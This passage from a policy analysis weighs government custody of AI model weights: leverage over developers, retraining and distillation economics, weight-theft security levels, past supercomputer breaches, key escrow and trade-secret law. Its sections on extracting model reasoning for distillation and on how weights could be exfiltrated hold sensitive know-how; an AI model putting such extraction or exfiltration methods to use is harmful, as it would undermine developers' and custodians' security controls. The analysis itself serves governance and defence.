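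We can learn much less from the dispute about models trained on public computers. The Pentagon was a customer and had not lent Anthropic the computers to train Claude, so it had no such loan to withhold and no claim to the only copy of the weights. It was also trying to remove a developer's restrictions, whereas a custody agreement would usually help a government enforce a developer's promises. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract, but the start-up has only one model. If the government held the only copy, the start-up would have no other business to support it during a dispute.

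### Government ownership of nuclear fuel

The United States government once owned the enriched uranium in privately owned nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence, but they leased the fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission. A company paid a yearly charge based on the value of the uranium it held, and paid separately for what its reactor used up.

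Congress ended this rule with the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964, which let companies own their fuel and required the commission to phase out its leases for power reactors by 1973. Companies still needed a licence to possess the material, so the government kept its authority over safety and security after it gave up ownership.

At first sight, exclusive custody of weights looks similar. The state would own or control the dangerous and valuable part, and a private company would build a business around it. But leasing gave the government power because of three physical facts about uranium:

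- A fuel rod can be in only one reactor at a time. If the commission took the fuel back, the reactor stopped.
- Reactors use up their fuel, so a company had to return for more, and the commission controlled the country's enrichment plants.
- Inspectors can weigh uranium. If some goes missing, the records and the scales will disagree.

None of these is true of a file that the developer can copy. If the start-up had leased its weights, it could return all 800 gigabytes on the last day of the lease and keep serving customers from a copy. The model doesn't wear out after a billion answers, although a competitor may release a better one. An inspector who found the original file intact still wouldn't know whether another copy existed.

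Exclusive custody tries to give weights the first of these properties by keeping every copy in one place. This works only as long as the egress controls stop copies from leaving. A start-up that got one copy of its weights out of the data centre would never need the government's copy again, whereas a company that stole one fuel rod would still need to refuel its reactor later.

Computing time resembles leased uranium more closely than weights do. A developer uses it up and needs more, and the government can meter the supply and refuse further requests. This gives the government some power over a developer that wants to train another model, even if the government has given up control of the first model's weights.

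The 1964 law suggests another way to control a finished model. A licence to run powerful models, like the licence to possess nuclear fuel, could cover every copy the start-up had, including those on its own servers. Inspectors would still struggle to find a hidden copy, but a start-up that sells a model's answers to the public can't easily hide its service. The government could fine the start-up or order it to stop running the model without having held the weights.

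## How long does that power last?

A government's power over a developer weakens as the model in its custody becomes cheaper to replace. In the start-up's case, a demand that cost $3 million to obey would work for about 11 months after training, and perhaps not at all if people could already download a comparable model. The power lasts longer when the government also controls something the developer needs to rebuild the model, such as confidential data.

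### Training the model again

Under exclusive custody the start-up can't take its weights, but it still has copies of the training code and data it brought. It could rent accelerators from a commercial cloud and train the model again. Retraining would cost $5.4 million on the day the first run ended, and the start-up would lose about $2 million in gross profit during the three months when it had nothing to sell. Leaving would cost about $7.4 million in total.

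Training an equally good model gets cheaper over time, because researchers keep finding ways to do it with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year.

| Months after training | Retraining | Three months' lost profit | Cost of walking away |
|---|---|---|---|
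| 0 | $5.4 million | $2.0 million | $7.4 million |
| 6 | $2.2 million | $2.0 million | $4.2 million |
| 12 | $0.9 million | $2.0 million | $2.9 million |
| 18 | $0.4 million | $2.0 million | $2.4 million |

Suppose obeying a government demand would cost the start-up $3 million. The threat to switch off the model works only while refusing would cost more than that. After t years, refusing costs (5.4 ÷ 6^t + 2) million dollars, which falls to $3 million when 6^t = 5.4. The threat therefore stops working after 0.94 years, or about 11 months.

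The dispute over university discounts would therefore come slightly too late for the government's threat to work. It begins a year after launch, when keeping the promise would cost the start-up $3 million, while breaking it and retraining the model would cost $2.9 million. The start-up would do marginally better to refuse, even if it were certain that the government would switch the model off for good. It could probably afford to retrain by then, having earned about $8 million in gross profit. In the first few months it might not have the money, which would strengthen the government's position.

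### How far to trust the 11 months

Ho and colleagues first used scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the computing used to train it, k is how much ability rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for the same ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

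This estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give annual gains of about fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether gains are the same for small and large training runs. A start-up also benefits only from the methods it knows about, and the leading companies keep some methods secret.

Hardware costs and timing matter as much. Gomes cites a Stanford report in which hardware costs fell about 30% a year, which would make retraining cheaper still. If the run needed a sixth of the computing, the three-month delay could also fall to 15 days on the same 1,000 accelerators. Or the start-up could train the replacement while the held model was still earning money, and refuse the demand only when the new one was ready.

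| Change to the calculation | How long a $3 million demand works |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| Computing needed falls fourfold a year | 15 months |
| Computing needed falls twentyfold a year | 7 months |
| Hardware costs also fall 30% a year | 9 months |
| The delay shrinks along with the training run | 6 months |
| The start-up trains the replacement before refusing | 7 months |

Most of these changes shorten the period, but the computing needed for experiments could lengthen it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs. The start-up wouldn't have to repeat all its experiments, but it would need new ones to adopt a new training method.

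### Switching to an open-weight model

The start-up may not need to train anything from scratch. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the best publicly available proprietary ones on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a proprietary model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

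Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well a substitute would work for the start-up's customers. Companies may also have had equally good models before releasing any, which would make the true lag longer.

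All these figures describe the past. A government deciding on custody needs a forecast of how long a rival will take to match today's best model. That forecast is a separate matter and less certain, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The lag also applies only to the most capable models, and the start-up's would probably not be one of them. If each accelerator did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training run would use about 3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. Better methods would make the start-up's model stronger than R1, but open-weight models have also improved a great deal since then. Unless the start-up specialised in something unusual, it could probably download a comparable model on the first day.

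In that case the government would have very little power over the start-up. Suppose the start-up could fine-tune the open model on its own data in two weeks for $200,000, losing about $300,000 in profit in the meantime. Walking away would then cost $500,000, so the start-up would refuse the $3 million demand. Even if a tenth of its customers disliked the substitute and left, costing another $1.6 million over two years, refusing would still be cheaper.

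If the start-up did have one of the best models in the world, an equivalent might appear after about four months, which is the average lag. The government's power would then collapse instead of declining gradually over 11 months.

### Distilling the held model

The start-up could also distil the held model by questioning it like any other customer and training a replacement on the answers. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. At the 143,000 tokens a second assumed for the start-up's service, the model would produce that much in under eight hours. The text would be about 16 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the size of the weights.

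Larger distilled models keep more of the original model's ability. R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%.

It also depends on whether the distiller can see the reasoning that the original model writes out before it answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a small Llama model, which solved 3% of a set of school maths problems after training on questions and answers alone, and more than half after training on worked solutions from commercial models. On a harder set, worked solutions raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. According to 许 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found a similar but smaller difference with a much stronger student model, which scored 80.4% on a coding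 test after training on full reasoning and 71.8% after training on summaries.

A host can therefore weaken distillation by hiding the model's reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the success rate of one set of attempts to extract that reasoning from 54.0% to 0.2%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Someone who bought 1% of the start-up's output could gather 4 billion tokens in about a month. A 90% cut would extend that to 11 months, and a 99% cut to almost nine years.

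These defences are designed to keep outsiders away, but the likely distiller here is the model's own developer. The start-up's engineers need some access to the reasoning to diagnose faults, so the host would have to monitor how much they took. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough either. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a small model consults a stronger one during long tasks and then learns by scoring its own attempts. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model performed about as well on software tasks as a larger model of the same generation. Both solved only about 30% of the tasks, so this is far from copying a leading model.

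#### How much distillation saves

In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategy and report much shorter development times and lower training costs. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, is more sceptical. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that developers use it mainly early in fine-tuning, to teach a model how to reason. A long process of trial-and-error training follows, and Lambert expects distillation to matter less as that process grows.

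Lambert's argument fits the start-up better than the agencies' argument does. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that a developer gains most from distillation when it lacks a full training process of its own, and the start-up already has one. Still, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing needed severalfold. If it cut the start-up's initial retraining cost to a third, or $1.8 million, the $3 million demand would work for only about four months.

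The start-up could even avoid the government's model altogether by training on text from another open-weight model, which no host could prevent by watching its outgoing traffic. The American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its own model on text generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

### The developer's next model

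Even a developer that never tries to copy the held model will eventually replace it. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists Zhipu's releases of GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. A government that had taken custody of the February model would have held a model two versions out of date by August.

Suppose the start-up expects to finish a new model on commercial machines nine months after the first. A shutdown in month eight would then cost it at most one month's profit, about $670,000. The threat of a shutdown would stop being enough to enforce a $3 million demand after four and a half months, because the start-up would then have less than that left to earn from the old model. Once the new model was finished, any power the government still had would come from a new loan of accelerators, not from the old weights.

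### When the power lasts longer

#### Confidential data

Cheaper training doesn't help a developer that can't get the data. The researchers behind Foresight, the NHS prediction model, would be unable to rebuild it on a commercial cloud because the health records can't leave NHS England's controlled environment. An open-weight model wouldn't contain what Foresight learned from 57 million people's histories. Distillation is the main remaining way to reproduce the model, and the environment's checks on outputs limit it.

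Keeping the weights matters because a developer with its own copy would no longer need the original records, at least until it wanted to update the model. Foresight's records end in December 2023, so its predictions of illness will slowly become outdated. Anyone who wanted to retrain it on newer records would have to return to NHS England.

Bodies other than the state can do this too. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In both cases the power lasts as long as nobody else can collect similar data. A ministry would have much less of it if companies could buy very similar records elsewhere.

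#### Public services

A model that hospitals have built into their daily work is harder for the start-up to replace. If the hospitals need three months to check a new version, the start-up would lose another three months of the hospitals' business after retraining. At the assumed $1 million a year for that business, the delay adds $250,000 to the cost of refusing the $3 million demand, so the demand would work for about 13 months instead of 11.

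This gain is small, and the hospitals' own losses in a dispute could outweigh it. Custody is more useful here for keeping the service running after the start-up has moved on to newer models, since a hospital may be happy with a version that commercial customers stopped using a year earlier.

#### Scarce computing

Some developers would still need the government's machines even if they had the weights. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI accelerators. If the start-up's customers insisted on keeping their data in a country where the state owned most of the accelerators, the start-up would have few other places to run its model.

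The state could use this power without holding the weights, because the power comes from the machines. Its power over any particular use would also fade as computing requirements fell. Gomes reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A service that needs a national computing centre today might run on a few rented servers in two years. New uses that need far more computing could keep capacity scarce, but the government would then have power over those uses rather than the original service.

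### When a few months are enough

For a dangerous model, the main aim may be to delay misuse, and even a few months of control could be worth a lot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker with such a model has an advantage while users remain unprotected.

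Suppose the start-up's model had been the first with this ability and the government held the only copy. The government could have let browser developers use it three or four months before anyone else, to find flaws and speed up their updates. The start-up might have been able to retrain the model elsewhere, but that would have taken time, and the company might have agreed to wait once it understood the danger. Since the government's aim was to keep attackers from using the model, it also wouldn't have had to win a dispute over the start-up's profits.

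The value of the delay depends on how quickly people can prepare. A browser company can release an update within weeks, while a hospital may take years to replace old equipment. If the ability helped someone make a biological weapon, a few months would probably be too short to develop a vaccine but might be enough to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

The government would also have to restrict who could query the model, because a dangerous ability can spread through distillation even if the weights never move. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If another developer had already published a model with the same ability, guarding the start-up's copy would give defenders no extra time.

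## Are weights safer or less safe in government hands?

A classified government site would probably protect the start-up's weights much better than the start-up could, but it could not easily serve the public. Publicly owned machines with outside connections are often shared research clusters, and in May 2020 intruders used stolen logins to get into nearly a dozen European supercomputers and data centres. A deposit copy can't make theft less likely, because thieves can still try to steal the start-up's own copy. The start-up would also have to trust the government.

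### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

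| Level | Who it should stop | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two proofs of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | All copies on a few monitored servers |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
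| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5, the highest level on its scale, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

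A group of security specialists from AI companies, government and data centres is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal.

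The start-up's model probably wouldn't attract an attacker like that, because people could probably download a comparable one. A criminal gang might still steal the weights to sell or publish them, so SL3 would be a sensible target. The commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recommends SL3 even for leading models, for much the same reason, although it says real assurance would take SL5.

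### How well developers protect their weights

AI companies don't publish ratings on this scale, so outsiders have to estimate them. Thiergart (2025) guessed in a May talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were well below that. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures from SL4. If both estimates are right, the companies have improved in a year but could still lose their weights to a foreign intelligence agency.

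The essay also describes a breach at Anthropic in April 2026. On the day the company began releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only, an unauthorised group reached the model through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. Using a model is a lesser breach than taking its weights, but a public host would also employ contractors and face the same risk.

A small start-up would struggle to reach even SL3. RAND expects an SL2 developer to have qualified security staff available at all times. It expects an SL3 developer to also have a programme for detecting dishonest employees and to pay an elite outside team to attack its systems. Ten security specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost the start-up $5 million over two years, almost a third of its expected gross profit. A government host could spread the cost of a similar team over many developers, which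 gives small companies a good reason to accept custody.

### What a classified facility can offer

Intelligence agencies already have buildings designed to keep secrets from other states. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the American standard for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. These rooms have shielding to block radio signals that might leak data, and entrances that stop anyone from following an authorised person in. Their draft also requires a second person to be present when someone works near the most sensitive machines.

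Governments can vet staff more thoroughly than companies can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5. A counter-intelligence service may also learn of a foreign agency's interest in a start-up long before the start-up does.

Hosting a leading model in such a place is feasible, since Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on its classified Venado supercomputer. But Venado serves researchers at the weapons laboratories, while the start-up's customers would connect over the internet. RAND says developers need more research before they can serve customers at SL5, and Thiergart lists as an open question whether a model could answer requests at that level at all. A classified vault is therefore much better suited to holding a deposit copy, which can stay on an encrypted disk until someone needs it, than to public hosting.

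Some of the start-up's engineers might not get the security clearance they would need to work directly with the model. Thiergart considers American clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also relies heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens. If ten of the start-up's 30 engineers could not get clearance, the other 20 would have to do all the work that required direct access.

Security clearances and physical security don't always prevent breaches. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. One of its examples is a collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained in 2017.

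A vault also leaves the start-up's training methods unprotected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A rival that learned the methods could train a similar model without stealing the weights.

Governments can share many of their advantages with developers without holding any weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments could warn developers about threats, help to vet their staff and let government hackers test their defences. If this help were voluntary, it would probably improve security only in some areas and at some companies. Mandatory standards with inspections would do more, but they would cost developers the most and could keep small firms out of the market.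 For a start-up that can't afford to meet those standards, custody may be a cheaper way to get similar protection.

### The May 2020 attacks on European supercomputers

Unlike classified sites, many public computing centres exist to give hundreds or thousands of researchers, many of them at other institutions, remote access to a shared machine.

In May 2020, intruders took advantage of this. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), an official Spanish notice, reported nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, including ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* names five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* adds systems in Jülich, Dresden, Munich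 and Barcelona, and at CSCS, the Swiss centre where universities later trained Apertus.

The intruders reportedly stole logins from university networks in China and Poland. SiliconANGLE (2020) explained that researchers often have accounts at several computing centres, so a login stolen at one can give access to another. Many researchers log in with an SSH key, a small file that replaces a password. The folder that holds the key usually also lists the other machines the user has connected to, and sometimes the usernames for them. An intruder who got into one account could therefore find out how to reach several more.

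In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) describes the attack at the University of Bath, where he led the response. Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users. A warning e-mail about ARCHER arrived late on May 11, and the next day the team found that intruders had used one Balena account. On May 13 the team came to believe that the intruders had compromised the machine itself, and took it offline until May 22. Everyone who had used Balena during the attack had to choose a new university password.

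Other centres responded similarly. CSCS cut off outside access until it had secured its systems, according to *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. ARCHER cancelled every user's existing keys and passwords, and from then on required both a key with its own passphrase and a password.

The intruders installed software that mined Monero, a cryptocurrency, on the machines. In some cases it ran only at night, when staff were less likely to notice. Davenport suspects the mining was meant to hide something else. During the incident he told the university that the team had no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything.

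An attack like this could have been disastrous for the start-up. Bath treated May 3 as the start of the attack, ten days before the shutdown. Ten days is long enough to copy the start-up's weights even through a connection limited to ten megabits a second, so the host would also have needed an alarm or a cap on total outgoing data.

Balena also had weaknesses that are common on research machines. Jobs could run for a week, so staff updated the software only about once a year, whereas RAND expects moderately frequent updates even at SL1. The company that assembled the system had gone out of business. Bath never found out how the intruders gained control, so it had to restart Balena without knowing whether it had fixed the flaw. Davenport's rule against keeping sensitive data on the cluster would have ruled out the start-up's weights.

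The Balena attack happened more than six years ago on a small university machine, but the same intruders also got into ARCHER, which had 40 times as many processor cores. To host commercial models, a government would need separate machines with their own logins, storage and staff. Giving the start-up a share of a research cluster would save money but probably leave its weights less secure than at a leading AI company.

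### Extra copies and shared vaults

RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding an extra copy with weaker protection. In the start-up's case, suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the company and a 1% chance of stealing them from a government vault. If the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of a theft is:

| Where the weights are | Chance of theft in a year |
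|---|---|
| With the start-up only | 5% |
| With the start-up and in the vault | About 6% |
| In the vault only | 1% |

A deposit copy always adds some risk, however good the vault is. The added risk can be very small if the copy is encrypted and offline and several parties hold shares of the key. Exclusive custody reduces the risk as long as the vault is safer than the start-up. A vault that ran the model for customers would be harder to protect than one that only stored it, so the 1% figure would be optimistic for public hosting.

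A vault that holds many models is a more attractive target. If 20 developers each held one model and faced a 5% annual risk of theft, thieves would steal one model a year on average and would almost never get all 20. If the vault held the only copies and faced a 1% annual risk of a break-in that exposed everything, the average would fall to one model every five years, but all 20 would be exposed at once.

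The 1% risk might not last either, because thieves would spend more on an attack that could win them 20 models. If the yearly risk rose above 5%, the vault would do worse than the developers even on average. The host could use separate keys, machines and staff for each model so that one break-in would not expose the rest, but this would use up some of the savings that made a shared vault attractive to small companies.

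### The Clipper chip and key escrow

The US government proposed a similar kind of custody in 1993, when it introduced the Clipper chip, a device that the National Security Agency had developed for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key in escrow, and police with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain the key and decrypt the call.

Each Clipper chip sent a block of data that police needed to find the right escrowed key, and the receiving chip refused the call if the block failed a short check. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that the check had only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try made-up blocks until one passed and then have an encrypted conversation that the escrowed key would not unlock. Few people bought the chip, and the project had ended by 1996.

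The government continued to promote other forms of key escrow. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, argued that any such system would have the same problems, however well it was designed. Stored keys would attract thieves, and the people guarding them might abuse their position. The system would also have to identify officers from more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies and answer their requests within two hours. Because police wanted access without the owner's knowledge, the owner, who had the most reason to notice a mistake, would not find out about it.

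Many of the same experts returned to the subject when British and American officials again asked for access to encrypted messages. *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann, 2015), a column summarising their report, warned that such access would do even more damage than in the 1990s. It illustrated the danger of relying on one institution with the theft from the Office of Personnel Management, which exposed sensitive data from numerous federal agencies. It also noted that Chinese hackers had broken into a Google database of surveillance targets.

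Some of these objections apply to weights much better than others:

| Objection to key escrow | Does it apply to weights? |
|---|---|
| A store of keys attracts thieves | Yes, especially if one vault holds many models |
| Insiders may abuse their access | Yes |
| Other governments will demand the same access | Yes |
| The system is too big and complex to secure | Mostly no, because a vault might hold a few dozen models for one government |
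| Police need keys within two hours | Mostly no, because an escrow release can take days or weeks |
| The owner doesn't know about the access | No for escrow, where the agent notifies the developer; partly for public hosting |
| The system keeps keys that users would otherwise delete | Partly, because an escrow agent may keep old versions that the developer has deleted |

Neumann notes that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that the police demand for fast access made this impractical. An escrow agent for weights has longer deadlines, so it can use both protections.

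Demands from other governments are a more serious problem. If the start-up sold its service in ten countries and each required a deposit copy with a 1% yearly risk of theft, the start-up's total risk would rise from 5% to about 14%. The countries could share one escrow agent, but they would have to agree on where to put it and when it should release the weights, which might be difficult if they were rivals.

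Theft of weights is also harder to remedy than theft of a telephone encryption key. The owner of a stolen key can protect future calls by switching to a new one. The start-up could train a new model, but the thief could keep using the old one indefinitely.

### When the government is the threat

All these precautions assume that the government wants to protect the weights. Abelson and colleagues warned that abuse could become official practice, and suggested that law enforcement agencies might use escrowed keys to help their own country's companies. A government could similarly pass the start-up's weights to a larger national competitor. RAND's levels mainly concern foreign spies, but RAND also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

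| Threat from the custodian | Main safeguard | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copying | Trusted execution environments and split keys | Good against individual staff, weak against a determined state |
| Unapproved military or surveillance use | Limits in the licence, and logs that an independent auditor checks | Moderate on an open network, weak on a classified one |
| Political pressure | Fixed grounds for suspension and an independent judge | Moderate where courts are independent, but slow |

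To help detect secret copying, the start-up could make tiny changes to the weights it deposits, so that a leaked copy would show where it came from. This would work only if the copy became public and nobody had altered it enough to hide the changes. An intelligence agency that used its copy quietly would probably never be caught. The law could keep intelligence agencies away from the vault by giving custody to a science ministry or an independent body, but the weights would then lose some of the protection of a classified site.

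**Unapproved use.** A government can switch a civilian machine to military use. Venado spent its first year on general scientific research before Los Alamos moved it to the classified network, according to NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The laboratory had always planned the move, and OpenAI agreed to the new use. But if a government moved the machine hosting the start-up's model to a classified network without permission, auditors without clearances could no longer check what the model was doing. The start-up would have to rely on its contract, much as Anthropic did when it could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

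The hosting agreement could require the start-up to contribute its share of the key whenever the model starts on a new machine. The start-up could then keep the model off a military network by withholding its share, unless the government already had a readable copy. For classified uses that the start-up had approved, an inspector with a clearance could check the logs and report to the legislature, though the value of these checks would depend on the inspector's independence and access.

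A government could put political pressure on the start-up without copying or misusing the weights. Officials could hold up an update, threaten to suspend the service, or ask the start-up to make the model less critical of a minister. If customers and the start-up could use attestation to check which version was running, officials would find it hard to change the model secretly. Attestation would not help if the start-up gave in and approved the change itself.

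The agreement could therefore list the only permitted grounds for suspension and require an independent judge to approve any suspension before it takes effect, except in an emergency. A later review may come too late for a small company. A judge temporarily blocked the US government's measures against Anthropic, but only about four weeks after they began.

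## What would developers lose, and would the law require compensation?

Public hosting could cost the start-up sales for as long as the hosting lasts, while a deposit copy would cost it little unless the government misused or released the weights. Contract terms can reduce most of these losses. In the United States, the government would probably owe no compensation if the start-up knew the custody terms before it accepted the computing time. The government might owe a lot if it demanded the weights afterwards or broke a promise to keep them secret.

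The start-up's expected gross profit of $8 million a year gives a sense of how large the commercial losses could be, but neither the Genesis Mission nor Foresight offers evidence on this.

### Trade secrets and a state competitor

Any deposit could expose the start-up's most valuable secrets to outsiders. A competitor could also learn how the start-up works from any fine-tuning code and data in the deposit. The risk is greatest when the government holds a readable copy. Under escrow, only the agent's testers handle the material before a release.

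The contract can limit who sees the deposit as well as how the government uses the model. American pesticide law, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) describes it, offers an example for the other terms. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must give its test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For ten years, the EPA may not use the data to approve a rival's product without the company's permission. Rivals can rely on some other data sooner if they offer to pay, and an arbitrator sets the price if the two companies can't agree. Weights lose their value much faster than pesticide data, so two years of exclusive use might protect most of the start-up's profit.

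The government could also become a competitor, either by using a deposit copy or by taking over a model it hosts. A ban on selling access would not be enough to protect the start-up, because hospitals that got the model free from the health ministry would stop paying the start-up $1 million a year. The contract could require the government to pay the start-up's normal price for each hospital the government serves, while the start-up still offers the service.

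### Downtime and customers' data

Slow or unreliable service is a problem only under public hosting. If the host closed for maintenance one day a month, the start-up would lose 12 days of sales a year. Cloud companies often credit customers part of their fee for downtime, but even a full refund for those days would leave the start-up short by about $264,000 in gross profit ($22,000 a day). It could ask for payments tied to lost profit, a guaranteed response time, and the right to run the model at a second approved site after 12 hours of downtime.

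Some customers will refuse to send their data to a government machine, however well the host protects it. If a tenth of the start-up's customers left, it would lose about $800,000 a year. Besides encryption and attestation, the contract could require officials to get the same warrant they would need to search a commercial cloud, and to tell the customer about the search unless a judge forbids it. A deposit copy doesn't cause this problem, because customers still send their questions to the start-up's own servers.

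### Foreign buyers

A French bank might trust an American company but worry about the American government. Under public hosting, officials could suspend the bank's service. If the government held only a deposit copy, officials could not suspend service, but they could study the weights to find inputs that make the model misbehave. Escrow with an independent agent reduces both worries.

Pesticide law also bars the EPA from giving a company's data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without that company's consent. In a partial dissent in the Monsanto case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that if officials used the company's secrets only inside the agency, its position in foreign markets would be unaffected, whereas publication could damage its business everywhere. A custody contract could similarly limit the government to using the weights for domestic public services and allow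 the start-up to use approved hosts abroad.

### Investors and acquirers

Suppose an acquirer would pay $20 million for the start-up if nobody else had the weights. If it sees a 10% chance that the government will release the deposited weights, which would halve that value, it should offer about $1 million less. The discount would probably be larger under exclusive custody, because the acquirer would be buying only a right to have a government host the model, and could not combine the weights with its own products or move them to its own data centres.

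The contract could let the start-up transfer its rights to a buyer, and give the government 30 days to object on listed grounds. Investors would prefer a buy-out clause, which would let the start-up repay the $5.4 million with interest and take the weights away. That would suit a government that mainly wanted a return on its money, but one that wanted to enforce safety promises would lose its power over the start-up just when the model had become valuable enough to buy back.

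### Are the weights property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The start-up would therefore have to show that it had a property interest in the weights.

Copyright probably wouldn't help. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that weights come from a mathematical training process and so lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents cover only some specific inventions. That leaves trade secrets. Mayer Brown's *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's presentation, lists what a company must show to protect part of an AI system this way:

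- The information is valuable because other people don't generally know it.
- The company makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.
- The company can describe it in court with reasonable precision.

The start-up's weights should pass all three tests if the company guards them well and everyone with access has agreed to keep them confidential. If it had built its model on open weights, it could claim only what its own training added.

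A California case shows why developers need to describe their trade secrets precisely. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a state law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that doing so would reveal valuable secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally and abstractly. xAI has appealed. The start-up would have an easier time, because it could point to a particular 800-gigabyte file.

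In the Monsanto case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It reasoned that an owner can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, and that the secret passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The most important part of the right is the ability to keep others from learning or using the secret. Once others know it or may use it, the owner has lost the property, even if the information is still useful to the owner.

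### Monsanto and conditions known in advance

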